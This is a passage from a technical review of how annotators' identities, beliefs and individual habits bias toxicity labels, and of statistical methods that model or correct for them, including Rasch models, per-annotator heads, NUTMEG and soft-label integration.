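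The direction of the differences also varies between datasets. In *ModelCitizens*, annotators from outside the targeted group gave higher toxicity ratings than members did to posts about LGBTQ people, black people and women, but lower ratings to posts about Asians. By contrast, Goyal and colleagues found LGBTQ raters slightly stricter than the control pool. Asking members of the targeted group may still be good advice, but researchers can't correct existing labels by assuming that outsiders are always too strict or always too lenient.

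### Beliefs and the kind of text

An annotator's race and gender only roughly indicate what they believe. *Annotators with Attitudes* describes two studies that measured beliefs directly. In the first, 641 Americans filled in questionnaires about their beliefs and rated the same 15 posts: five anti-Black, five in African American English (AAE) and five vulgar but harmless. The table shows how their answers correlated with their average ratings. A dash means the study found no significant correlation.

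| Annotator's views | Anti-Black posts, rated racist | AAE posts, rated racist | Vulgar posts, rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Hate speech does harm | 0.53 | – | – |
| Offensive speech should be free | −0.47 | – | – |
| Traditionalism | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |

People with more racist beliefs saw less racism in anti-Black posts and slightly more in AAE posts. Subtracting an annotator's general strictness would not correct for this, because the same person is too lenient on one kind of text and too strict on the other. But the effect is much larger for anti-Black posts, where racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation between annotators, than for AAE posts, where they account for less than 1%.

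In the second study, which was closer to ordinary data collection, a pool of 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets, with six ratings per post. The pattern for anti-Black posts was the same. Conservative annotators rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist, particularly posts with the in-group spelling of the N-word.

The researchers also compared these ratings with scores from Perspective API. For anti-Black posts, the scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators high in racist beliefs and 0.17 with those of annotators low in them (p = 0.056). The researchers call this a pilot study, and the difference may have a cause other than bias in the classifier. If annotators low in racist beliefs rate nearly all anti-Black posts as very racist, their ratings vary little, which would limit how strongly any classifier's scores could correlate with them.

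Maurer and colleagues looked for such combinations of annotator and text in four datasets, with a statistical model that gives each annotator and each comment its own baseline. In two datasets, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect by itself, but several did in combination with the text. For example, in a set of 1,500 Reddit comments, hateful words had a larger effect on the ratings of older annotators.

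They also tested whether such effects recur. D3CODE has ratings of 4,402 comments by 4,309 people, so they randomly divided the annotators into two similar halves and analysed each separately. Only about half of the effects appeared in both. A pattern found in one sample of Egyptian annotators, for example, may be absent from the next.

This suggests that many habits belong to individuals more than to groups. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) provides similar evidence. Training language models with annotators' gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve predictions of their ratings, while training on each person's own past ratings gave a relatively large improvement.

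### Treating each annotator as an environment

If habits are individual, each annotator can serve as an environment in the sense of invariant risk minimisation. Core features should relate to the label in the same way for every annotator, which distinguishes them from annotator-specific artefacts. *The Invariant Ground Truth of Affect* (Makantasis, Pinitas and colleagues, 2022) used this idea to find unreliable annotators, though in ratings of arousal rather than toxicity. Fifty people played three shooter games for two minutes each, then watched the recordings and rated how aroused they had felt from moment to moment.

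The method works as follows:

1. Turn each stretch of video into a list of 768 numbers, the features.
2. For each person $e$, compute the correlation between every feature and that person's ratings, and keep only its sign. This gives a vector $R^e \in \{-1, 0, 1\}^{768}$.
3. Use a standard outlier-detection algorithm to find people whose vectors are unlike most others, and drop their data.
4. Optionally, keep only the features whose sign is the same for at least a share $\lambda$ of the remaining people.

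Makantasis and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict which of two moments a person had rated higher, and tested each one on people left out of the training data. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. To rule out an effect of sample size, they also trained on the same number of people drawn either from those they had kept or from all 50.

| Game | People dropped | Accuracy, dropped people | Accuracy, as many kept people | Accuracy, as many random people |
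|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heist | 16 | 54% | 67% | 60% |
| Topdown | 8 | 55% | 62% | 60% |
| Shootout | 16 | 53% | 76% | 65% |

Keeping only features that had the same sign for 70% of people raised accuracy further, to between 67% and 82% when all the kept people were included. The method clearly finds people whose ratings don't fit the common pattern, but it is less clear that their ratings are wrong. Leaving out the people who are hardest to predict will raise accuracy even if those people reported their feelings perfectly.

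The rule would miss the annotator in the example of 10,000 comments if it were applied to toxicity labels. Her labels correlate positively with the word "gay", but so do everyone else's, because 35% of the comments with the word are toxic by their standards, compared with only about 10% of all comments. Her correlation has the same sign as theirs and differs only in size.

The outlier rule could do harm with AAE. Suppose eight of ten annotators mark harmless uses of "ass" and similar words as toxic, while the other two, who speak the dialect, do not. The two speakers have the unusual vectors, so the rule may drop them as outliers. With $\lambda = 0.7$, "ass" would then pass as an invariant feature. The calculation does not distinguish a well-informed minority from a careless one. Makantasis and colleagues see part of this problem, and want to replace the division into normal people and outliers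 with several clusters to avoid making the data less representative.

Most toxicity datasets also have too few labels per person to compute a correlation for each annotator. Annotators in D3CODE gave about 32 ratings each. If 2% of comments contain "gay", most of them would see one such comment or none.

### Splitting the data by annotator

Geva and colleagues recommend that the people behind the test data should not also be behind the training data. Anyone with disaggregated labels can turn this into a test for annotator-specific artefacts, by comparing a split by annotator with a random one. In the 10,000-comment example, consider a classifier that goes by the word alone whenever a comment contains "gay":

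| Who labelled the test comments | Toxic share of training comments with "gay" | Decision on comments with "gay" | Agreement with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random mix of all annotators | 55% | Flags all | 55% |
| Some of the other annotators | Over 55% | Flags all | 35% |
| The annotator with the habit | 35% | Flags none | 0% |

The problem doesn't show up under the random split because her labels are in both the training and test sets. It shows up under either split by annotator, but only if someone measures accuracy separately on the comments containing "gay". These comments make up 2% of the data, so a fall in accuracy on them from 55% to 35% lowers overall accuracy by only 0.4 points.

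Toxicity data need more care than Geva and colleagues' datasets, because several people usually label the same comment. If the split separates only the annotators, the classifier may see a test comment during training with someone else's label. Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, therefore kept both comments and annotators separate between the training and test sets. If a fifth of the comments and a fifth of the annotators are held out for testing, this method leaves only 64% of the labels for training and 4% for testing, and the rest can't be used. The random split should use the same number of labels, or differences in the results will partly reflect the amount of data.

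A fair test also averages over many pairs of splits, because results can vary widely between splits. Cai and Zafarani made 1,400 splits of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus to find out when information about annotators helps. On one split, a classifier given only the text had an AUC of 92%, and adding demographics changed nothing. On another, the AUC was 65%, and demographics added 1.3 points. Differences this large could easily hide the effect of an annotator's habit.

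Geva and colleagues could explain a drop in accuracy on new annotators by moving some of those annotators' examples into the training data. Their model could recognise an annotator's writing and adapt. The same test will not explain a drop for a toxicity classifier that sees only the comment, because it has no information about whose label to predict (a classifier with a separate output for each annotator does). Toxicity data allow a more direct check: comparing the new annotators' labels with other people's labels on the same comments, so that the difficulty of the comments is the same for everyone.

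Testing a classifier on labels from annotators who were not in the training set reveals only labelling habits that differ between the two groups. If nearly all annotators mistake African American English for abuse, the training and test labels contain the same mistake, so accuracy will not fall. Detecting that error requires test labels from people who know the dialect.

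## Modelling each annotator separately from the text

A toxicity label depends on both the comment and the person who judged it. If a statistical model can estimate both influences at once, it may be possible to subtract the annotator's. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, collected a dataset for this purpose. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, rated by 11,143 crowdworkers in the United States. Annotators answered ten questions about each comment, from how negative its sentiment was to whether it supported genocide.

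### A severity score for each annotator

The dataset uses a Rasch model, a method from educational testing that can separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions and the strictness of the examiner. Here the comment takes the place of the pupil:

$$\log\frac{p_{nijk}}{p_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

$p_{nijk}$ is the probability that annotator $j$ gives comment $n$ the rating $k$ on question $i$, where higher ratings mean more hateful. $\theta_n$ is the hatefulness of the comment, $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of the question, and $\tau_k$ is the extra difficulty of choosing rating $k$ over the one below it. $\alpha_j$ is the annotator's severity. Like a severe examiner who gives low marks, an annotator with high severity gives lower hatefulness ratings.

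For a yes-or-no question, the last three terms add up to a threshold. Suppose a comment has a hatefulness of 1.0, and two annotators have thresholds of 1.5 and −0.5. The first calls it hateful with a probability of $1/(1+e^{0.5})$, or 38%, and the second with a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1.5})$, or 82%. An average of the labels would depend heavily on which kind of annotator labelled the comment. The Rasch model accounts for each annotator's threshold, so it can estimate a hatefulness of 1.0 in either case.

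It can do this only if the thresholds can be estimated, which requires annotators to rate some of the same comments. If one person rated only mild comments and another only vicious ones, nobody could tell a severe annotator from a mild set of comments. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, therefore gave each annotator 20 comments that other people also rated and six from a fixed reference set. (This is not the Kennedy whose team penalised the importance of identity terms.) The shared comments connected all the annotators in a single network.

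The resulting scale runs from about −8 to +5. "I'm bi. And a good listener if you need a friend" scores −2.99, and a call to deport or kill an ethnic group scores 2.69. The question about genocide was the hardest to answer "yes" to, with a difficulty of 3.11, compared with 0.86 for the question of whether the comment was hate speech.

### What the correction can and cannot remove

Annotators agreed only weakly on the ten questions, with Krippendorff's alpha below 0.5. This need not be a problem in a Rasch model, because two people with different thresholds should give different answers. Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 0.94 for both the comment scores and the severities, where 1 would mean no measurement error.

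High reliability means the estimates are precise, but it doesn't show that the corrected scores are closer to the truth than plain averages would be. Kennedy and colleagues' tests of neural networks don't settle the question either, because they measured error against the corrected scores. In those tests, a network that received each annotator's severity and predicted the ten answers had an average error of 0.849 points, compared with 0.861 for one that predicted the final score directly.

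The Rasch model also assumes that an annotator is equally severe on every kind of comment. In the example of 10,000 comments, suppose the annotator who marks every mention of "gay" as toxic labelled 3,100 comments, 62 of which contain the word. She would call 10.9% of her comments toxic, while others would call 9.6% of them toxic. The model would estimate that she is slightly more severe than average, and most of the effect of her habit would remain in the scores of the comments she rated.

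Psychologists have tests for whether an annotator's severity varies with the material. Kennedy and colleagues suggest testing whether it varies with dialect, but leave this to future work.

The quality checks could even make the problem worse. Sachdeva and colleagues removed annotators whose answers differed too much from the model's predictions, who had extreme severities, or who failed other checks, such as one for working too fast. This left 8,472 annotators and 39,565 comments. The first of these checks, like the outlier rule that Makantasis and colleagues used, could remove someone who knows a dialect that others misread.

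### One output head per annotator

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran proposed a more flexible model in 2022, which gives each annotator a small classifier of their own:

1. A shared encoder, such as BERT, turns comment $x$ into a list of numbers $e(x)$.
2. Each annotator $j$ has a separate output layer, or head, which computes the scores $W_j e(x) + b_j$ for the possible labels.
3. Each label trains the head of the person who gave it, along with the shared encoder.
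4. For a single verdict on a new comment, the model combines the predictions of all the heads.

A head can represent the habit in the example, because $W_j$ can give the word "gay" a large weight for one annotator and none for the others. But each head has hundreds of weights, and many crowdworkers label only 20 or 30 comments.

Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, tried to solve this with a model called AART. It has one head for everyone and represents each annotator $a_j$ by a learned list of numbers $f(a_j)$, an embedding, which it adds to the text:

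$$g(x, a_j) = e(x) + f(a_j)$$

The training loss penalises large embeddings. It also includes a term that moves two annotators' embeddings closer together when they give a text the same label and further apart when they don't.

They compared AART with separate heads and with an ordinary classifier trained on majority labels. Each model had to predict every individual label in two sets of tweets rated for offensiveness, one of them from the dialect experiment by Sap and colleagues, and in a set of posts rated for irony. The table gives F1 in per cent, averaged over ten runs. "Per annotator" weights all annotators equally, while "all labels" gives more weight to people who labelled more texts.

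| Dataset | Measure | Majority labels | Separate heads | AART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | Per annotator | 66.8 | 61.9 | 69.7 |
| Offensive tweets | All labels | 72.0 | 74.2 | 77.4 |
| Dialect tweets | Per annotator | 68.6 | 66.6 | 71.1 |
| Dialect tweets | All labels | 72.0 | 77.7 | 80.0 |
| Irony | Per annotator | 58.6 | 57.3 | 59.7 |
| Irony | All labels | 60.2 | 66.8 | 66.2 |

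A model with a separate head for each annotator beat the majority classifier when scored over all labels, but did worse when every annotator counted equally. Mokhberian and colleagues attribute the worse result to the many annotators who labelled too few examples to train their own heads. AART beat the majority classifier on both measures, although its per-annotator gain on irony is about as small as the variation between runs.

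AART gets there by giving up most of what a separate head could learn. If the shared output layer $W$ is linear, as they describe it for the ordinary classifier, then

$$W\big(e(x) + f(a_j)\big) = W e(x) + W f(a_j).$$

The annotator's part, $W f(a_j)$, is the same for every text. For a yes-or-no label, it represents how much stricter or more lenient a person is by a fixed amount, like the severity in a Rasch model. It therefore cannot represent someone who differs from other annotators only on comments containing the word "gay".

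How much a severity score misses depends on how many labels each annotator gave. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) tested both kinds of model on 35,108 tweets, which 23 people had labelled for the moral values they express, giving about 5,600 labels each. An ordinary BERT classifier predicted individual labels with an average F1 of 62.6. Adding a fixed adjustment for each annotator raised this to 66.8, and using a separate linear layer for each raised it to 72.8. With that many labels, more than half of the improvement came from differences between annotators that depend on the text, which a severity score can't capture.

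### Annotator traits in the shared encoder

Training does not force these models to keep information about the comment in the encoder and information about the annotators in the heads. Ren and colleagues write that training their annotator layer also feeds information about the annotators into BERT. They regard this as an advantage because they aim to predict what each person will say, but it is a problem for anyone who wants a text representation free of annotators' habits.

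Suppose the encoder at first barely distinguishes "gay" from other words. The head for the annotator with the habit then makes errors predicting her labels, and training reduces them by changing both the head and the encoder, so the encoder comes to represent the word more prominently. The other heads can give the word a weight of zero, but a head trained on few labels, or a new classifier built on the same encoder, may use it as an easy cue.

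A habit that most annotators share reaches the text side more directly. Adding 1 to every annotator's bias and subtracting 1 from the score of every text leaves all predictions the same, so the data cannot determine where the zero point lies. Ren and colleagues settle this for their simpler model with a penalty on the average bias:

$$\mathcal{R} = \Big\| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} B_j \Big\|^2$$

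$B_j$ holds the biases of annotator $j$ towards each label, and $N$ is the number of annotators. The average annotator is therefore unbiased by definition. In the earlier case of eight annotators who mistake AAE for abuse and two who know the dialect, the text score will be "probably toxic", and the two will appear to be the biased ones.

One way to keep annotators' influence out of the text representation is to fix the representation before modelling them. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, which models people and language models that judge whether chatbot answers are safe. They drew up a list of 483 concepts, such as "ammunition", with help from GPT-4o, and used a separate language model to mark which occur in each text. They then fitted a simple model for each annotator, such as a logistic regression on the concepts.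 These models predicted the labels of language-model annotators with over 80% accuracy.

Since every annotator's model gets the same features, any difference between two models must come from how the annotators use those features. In toxicity data, a habit like the one in the example could show up as a large weight on "sexual orientation" in one person's model and a weight near zero in everyone else's. But the method can reveal a habit only if the list includes a concept for it, so a list with no concept for AAE would hide the dialect problem. The model that marks the concepts may also be biased.

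### Is disagreement error or information?

When an annotator disagrees with the rest, the disagreement alone doesn't show whether to correct her labels or learn from them. The older approach, dating to Dawid and Skene in 1979, assumes that each text has one true label, so it treats annotators who often depart from the consensus as less reliable and gives their labels less weight. Critics answer that offensive language may have no single true label, or that the minority may know something the majority doesn't.

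Fleisig and colleagues (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, apply the second argument to text that may harm a particular group. They argue that the group's members are usually well placed to judge the harm, because they would suffer it and have the most relevant experience. A majority vote seldom reflects their view if they are a small part of the annotator pool. For example, if they make up 10% of annotators and five people rate each comment, they would form a majority on fewer than one comment in a hundred.

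Fleisig and colleagues trained one model to predict which group a comment targets and another to predict how a given person would rate it on a scale from 0 to 4. They described each person to the second model in a sentence or two of plain text. When the second model saw only the comment, its predictions were off by 0.88 points on average. Adding either demographic details or answers to a survey about online experiences reduced the error to 0.79, and adding both reduced it to 0.69. The combined system predicted the average ratings of the targeted group's members 22% better than a model that ignored who was rating.

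The result shows that a model can estimate the targeted group's opinion. Whether that opinion should override the majority's depends on the argument about harm and experience, which prediction errors cannot test. The estimate depends on identifying the right group. On 100 comments that the researchers labelled by hand, the system identified the groups exactly 58% of the time and at least partly 81% of the time.

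A second study with the same source data seems to contradict the first. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) uses 111,780 ratings by 5,002 people and starts from the model with one head per annotator. The researchers added a layer for each demographic group between the encoder and the heads, so that all women, for example, shared one. For comparison, they also assigned people to groups at random.

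The demographic layers brought no significant improvement for gender, age, education or sexual orientation. For women, F1 was 62.23 without group layers, 62.25 with them and 62.41 with random groups. (The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what holds for a group on average holds for each of its members.)

The two studies addressed different questions. Fleisig and colleagues' model had no other information about the annotator, so even a rough description helped. Orlikowski and colleagues' model had already learned from each annotator's own labels, and demographics added nothing further.

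Some of the first study's gain may also come from recognising individual annotators. Fewer than 9% of the distinct combinations of demographic and survey answers belonged to more than one annotator, so a full set of answers usually identified one person. Identification numbers did not help Fleisig and colleagues' model, perhaps because a language model can extract little information from a number. But on the same dataset, adding them to demographics reduced the error of an earlier system by Gordon and colleagues from 0.81 to 0.61.

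Demographics can still matter. Orlikowski and colleagues used comments of all kinds, and they expect demographics to help more when the texts are about the groups in question, which is the case Fleisig and colleagues studied.

### Separating group disagreement from careless labels

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, accept part of both positions. Their model allows each group of annotators its own true label and treats departures from that label as mistakes. It assumes that labels arise as follows:

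1. For each text $i$ and group $k$, there is a true label $T_{ik}$. Before seeing any data, the model considers every label equally likely.
2. Each time annotator $j$ labels a text, she pays attention with probability $c_j$, her competence.
3. If she pays attention, she gives her group's true label.
4. If not, she picks a label according to her own habits, whatever the text says. Ivey and colleagues call this spamming, although it includes honest mistakes.

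The probability that she gives label $a$ is therefore

$$P(A_{ij} = a) = c_j\,[a = T_{ik}] + (1 - c_j)\,\xi_j(a),$$

where the bracket is 1 if $a$ is the true label and 0 otherwise, and $\xi_j(a)$ is how often she picks $a$ when she isn't paying attention. The fitting procedure looks for the competences and true labels that best explain the data.

To test NUTMEG, Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, who labelled 500 texts with five labels per text. They varied the share of texts on which the groups disagreed from 0 to 100% and the average rate of spamming from 0 to 25%. As disagreement rose, methods that assume one true label became steadily worse at recovering the minority's view. NUTMEG recovered most of it and lost little accuracy for the majority. Its estimates of competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with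 0.58 for MACE, the most similar older method.

The simulated annotators behaved exactly as the model assumes, but real people won't. Minority accuracy was still lower than majority accuracy, and it fell by about four points as spamming rose from 0% to 25%. With five labels per text and a 20% minority, about a third of the texts have no minority label, and many others have only one.

NUTMEG also overestimated how often the groups disagreed when disagreement was rare, and underestimated it when disagreement was nearly constant. Ivey and colleagues suggest that even a single contrary label shifts the estimate near these extremes. The model's starting assumption that the two groups' true labels are unrelated probably contributes.

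Consider a text with one minority label, "toxic", from someone with a competence of 80% who picks at random when not paying attention. The model puts the chance that her group really considers the text toxic at 90%, whatever the majority thinks. Now suppose the majority considers it harmless and the groups in fact disagree on only 5% of texts. The correct figure is then

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 32\%.$$

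The annotator's label is more likely to be a mistake than a sign of group disagreement, but NUTMEG would treat it as disagreement. This matters for toxicity data, where Goyal and colleagues found that pools of annotators with different identities differed little on average. If true disagreement between groups is rare, NUTMEG would exaggerate it in real datasets.

The researcher also has to choose the groups. NUTMEG can preserve the judgement of the two annotators who know AAE if they form their own group, but it will probably treat their labels as spam if the groups are based on gender. In real data with demographic information, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels did better than those trained on labels from older methods, so the usual demographic groups can be of some use.

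### Setbacks on disputed posts

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found that separate heads helped least where annotators disagreed, the opposite of what might be expected if such heads preserve minority views. They used HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three annotators as "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal". They trained three versions of BERT, one on the majority labels, one on the shares of the three votes, and one with a separate head for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts. They compared each version's predictions with the majority label. Figures are percentages, and the gap is in percentage points.

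| Test posts | Majority labels | Vote shares | Separate heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three annotators agreed | 80.1 | 80.2 | 82.6 |
| Annotators disagreed | 57.9 | 57.7 | 54.5 |
| Gap | 22.2 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
| Disagreed, majority said "offensive" | 45.4 | 46.2 | 24.5 |
| Disagreed, majority said "hate speech" | 74.3 | 73.0 | 76.0 |

A sizeable gap is unavoidable with this measure. Suppose 60% of all possible annotators would call a post hate speech and the other 40% would call it offensive. If three of them split two to one, the majority label is "hate speech" only 60% of the time. A model that always predicted the more common opinion among all possible annotators would be right on 60% of such posts, not much more than the 58% in the table.

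The wider gap for separate heads is harder to dismiss, particularly the collapse on offensive posts. But the test gives little evidence about whether the heads learned individual views, because Muhumuza and colleagues averaged all 106 heads for each prediction. They acknowledge that averaging can erase the minority opinions the heads were meant to preserve. A fairer test would compare each head's predictions with its own annotator's labels.

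On errors where annotators had disagreed only between "hate speech" and "offensive", the separate heads had an average confidence of 50%, compared with 71% for the model trained on majority labels. Muhumuza and colleagues suggest sending posts with low-confidence predictions to human reviewers. But averaging conflicting predictions automatically lowers confidence, so this would work only if confidence remained higher on correct answers.

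They also checked whether annotators disagreed because they were careless. HateXplain's annotators had marked the words that justified their labels, and in 58% of the pairs split between "hate speech" and "offensive", both annotators had marked largely the same words. The marked words overlapped about as much when annotators chose different labels as when they chose the same one. This fits a difference in thresholds, as in the Rasch model, better than it fits inattentive reading.

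Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the remedy is to change how the data are labelled, and predict that a graded scale of harm would reduce disagreement. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus gives some reason to doubt this prediction. Its annotators mostly answered on five-point scales and still agreed weakly, and agreement rose when Sachdeva and colleagues merged answers into fewer levels. A graded scale may record the disagreement more accurately without reducing it.

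### Annotators who differ from everyone else

In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested such models on 46 datasets, using 15 algorithms that fill in missing ratings. Prediction error was lower for annotators who tended to agree with others, but it did not differ significantly with how many texts an annotator had rated. This is surprising because separate heads did so badly for people with few labels in the tests of AART.

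The set-up makes annotators who agree with others somewhat easier to predict. Every text in the test also had at least one rating in the training data, so an algorithm could often do well by copying other annotators' ratings. The result also does not show why the unusual annotators were hard to predict. They may have clicked at random, which no method can predict, or held consistent minority views, which a good enough model could predict.

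Separate heads can still help such people more than other annotators. *Personalization up to a Point* (Moscato, Hu and colleagues, 2025) classed 155 annotators as extreme because they rated more than half of their texts harmless while the most common label was "hateful". An ordinary classifier trained on majority labels predicted their answers with an F1 of 0.544, and separate heads raised this to 0.673. For everyone else, F1 rose from 0.693 to 0.746.

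The improvement came from reproducing the extreme annotators' leniency. For 62% of them, the model predicted "not hateful" for every test text. On HateCheck, a set of test sentences that includes explicit threats against groups, the heads for extreme annotators detected 42% of the hateful sentences, compared with 87% for the other heads.

Moscato and colleagues want users to set their own limits on what they see, but without illegal hate speech passing as harmless. They therefore let a second classifier, based on the European Union's legal definition, overrule the heads when it is confident enough. The heads had isolated the extreme annotators' habit, but the labels alone could not show that it should be overruled, so the second classifier relies on a legal standard from outside the data.

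## Learning how far to trust each annotator: soft-label integration

A small set of trusted labels can also provide the outside standard. In *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) used 1,000 such labels both to decide how much each annotator's label should count on each text and to make the classifier depend less on spurious features.

In one example, a user asks a chatbot for the website for the Dark Web, a part of the internet that ordinary browsers cannot reach. The chatbot names Tor, an anonymous network, as a way in, then adds a warning that starts "I must remind you that". The correct label is "toxic", but a classifier labelled the answer non-toxic. Chatbots mostly use such phrases when they refuse or urge caution, so the phrases predict harmless answers. In this dataset, 82% of the non-toxic answers contain "I cannot" and 81% contain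 "I'm sorry".

Three human annotators called the same answer toxic, while three language-model annotators called it non-toxic. One model's stated reason was the cautionary tone, so the phrase that misled the classifier may also have misled some of the annotators. If so, the phrase is both a spurious feature and an annotator-specific artefact.

"Toxic" here covers 14 kinds of content based on OpenAI's 2023 usage policy, from child abuse and malware to tailored financial advice.

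### From six votes to one soft label

The method trains two networks together. One is the toxicity classifier. The other, the weight network, reads a text and gives each of the $M$ annotators a weight for it. The weights $v_{i1}, \dots, v_{iM}$ for text $i$ are positive and sum to 1. If $y_{ij}$ is the label that annotator $j$ gave the text, the soft label for class $c$ is the total weight of the annotators who chose that class:

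$$\bar{y}_{ic} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} v_{ij}\,[y_{ij} = c]$$

The bracket is 1 if the annotator chose $c$ and 0 otherwise. Here is an invented example with six annotators:

| Annotator | Label | Weight | Contribution to "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Toxic | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Person 2 | Toxic | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Person 3 | Non-toxic | 0.15 | 0 |
| Model 1 | Non-toxic | 0.10 | 0 |
| Model 2 | Non-toxic | 0.10 | 0 |
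| Model 3 | Toxic | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Soft label** | | **1.00** | **0.65** |

A plain count of the votes would give 50%. The difference changes how strongly the text influences training. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the push on the classifier's score equals the soft label minus the predicted probability. If the classifier currently gives the text a 20% chance of being toxic, the push is 0.45 with the weights and 0.30 without them.

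Unlike a severity score, the weights depend on the text, so they could in principle represent an annotator who is unreliable only on comments containing the word "gay".

### Adjusting the weights with a trial step

Let $\theta$ stand for the classifier's parameters and $w$ for those of the weight network. The aim is

$$\min_{w}\ \mathcal{R}(\theta^*(w)) \quad \text{such that} \quad \theta^*(w) \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta; w).$$

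$\mathcal{L}$ is the average loss on the training texts, measured against their soft labels. $\mathcal{R}$ is the GroupDRO loss, which is the loss of the worst group on the clean set. The weights should be those for which ordinary training on the soft labels produces the best classifier for the worst group.

Solving this exactly would mean training a whole classifier for every candidate set of weights. Cheng and colleagues instead alternate between the two networks, with three operations at each time step $t$:

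1. **Trial step.** Update the classifier with the current soft labels, without keeping the result: $\theta' = \theta_t - \mu \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_t; w_t)$.
2. **Weight update.** Change the weight network so that the trial classifier would have had a lower worst-group loss: $w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha \nabla_w \mathcal{R}(\theta')$.
3. **Real step.** Go back to the old classifier and update it with the new soft labels: $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \mu \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_t; w_{t+1})$.

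The step sizes are $\mu$ for the classifier and $\alpha$ for the weights. The trial step is needed because the weights affect the clean loss only through the classifier they help train.

The chain rule shows what makes a weight go up or down. For a batch of $n$ training texts,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{R}(\theta')}{\partial v_{ij}} = -\frac{\mu}{n}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{R}(\theta') \cdot \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x_i, y_{ij}),$$

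where $\ell(x_i, y_{ij})$ is the classifier's loss on text $x_i$ if annotator $j$ is right. The product on the right is positive when training on that annotator's label would also lower the loss of the worst group, and the weight then tends to rise. Suppose the worst group consists of toxic answers about hacking and the Dark Web. Training on "toxic" for the answer about Tor should help with that group, so votes for "toxic" gain weight.

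### What the convergence theorem assumes

Cheng and colleagues prove that the worst-group loss on the clean set never rises from one step to the next, provided that $\mu \le 2k/L$. The proof needs two assumptions:

- The worst-group loss is smooth, so its gradient cannot change by more than $L$ times the distance that the parameters move.
- For some constant $k$, every step satisfies $\nabla \mathcal{R}(\theta') \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_t; w_{t+1}) \ge k\,\|\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_t; w_{t+1})\|^2$.

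Smoothness limits how far the loss can depart from a straight-line prediction. Together with the second assumption this gives

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta_{t+1}) - \mathcal{R}(\theta_t) \le -\mu\Big(k - \frac{L\mu}{2}\Big)\|\nabla \mathcal{L}\|^2,$$

which is at most zero for the permitted step sizes. They conclude that the model stays robust on the worst group and that the procedure can effectively mitigate spurious features.

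The second assumption does nearly all the work. With a positive $k$, it states that every training step on the annotators' labels also leads downhill for the worst clean group, which is almost what the theorem is supposed to establish. If all annotators mislabel the comments of one group in the same way, training on their labels leads uphill for that group and the assumption fails. The smoothness assumption is doubtful too, because the gradient of a maximum jumps whenever a different group becomes the worst. (The proof also evaluates the gradient of $\mathcal{R}$ at three slightly different points without accounting for the differences.)

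A second theorem shows that if all gradients are bounded and training lasts $T$ steps, with $\alpha$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ and $\mu$ proportional to $1/T$, then the smallest squared gradient of $\mathcal{R}$ with respect to the weights shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$. However, the chain-rule formula above contains the factor $\mu$, so making $\mu$ proportional to $1/T$ shrinks this gradient by itself, even if the weights are far from an optimum. The theorems therefore give little reason to expect good weights, and the case for the method rests on its experiments.

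### Results on chatbot questions and answers

The security company Sec3 provided 6,941 questions that users might ask a chatbot and 28,194 answers. The questions fall into 15 categories (the 14 kinds of toxic content and "none of the above"), and the answers are either toxic or not. Three trained people and three language models (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2) labelled every text. Each task also had 1,000 clean examples for adjusting the weights and about 2,000 for testing.

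To form groups, the company identified 15 topics with a topic model, which finds words that tend to occur together, and Cheng and colleagues combined these topics with labels. They used RoBERTa-large as the classifier and the smaller RoBERTa-base as the weight network, and ran each experiment three times. The figures are average percentages.

| Training method | Questions: average | Questions: worst group | Answers: average | Answers: worst group |
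|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73.83 | 66.62 | 79.22 | 59.64 |
| Majority vote with GroupDRO | 74.88 | 68.16 | 79.80 | 62.26 |
| One model per annotator, then a vote | 70.70 | 56.57 | 81.10 | 57.89 |
| Plain soft labels | 74.81 | 67.68 | 85.52 | 62.57 |
| GroupDRO on the clean set alone | 65.27 | 54.07 | 84.95 | 67.11 |
| Learned weights, no groups | 75.76 | 66.70 | 86.72 | 68.30 |
| Learned weights with groups | 78.41 | 69.44 | 89.80 | 77.82 |

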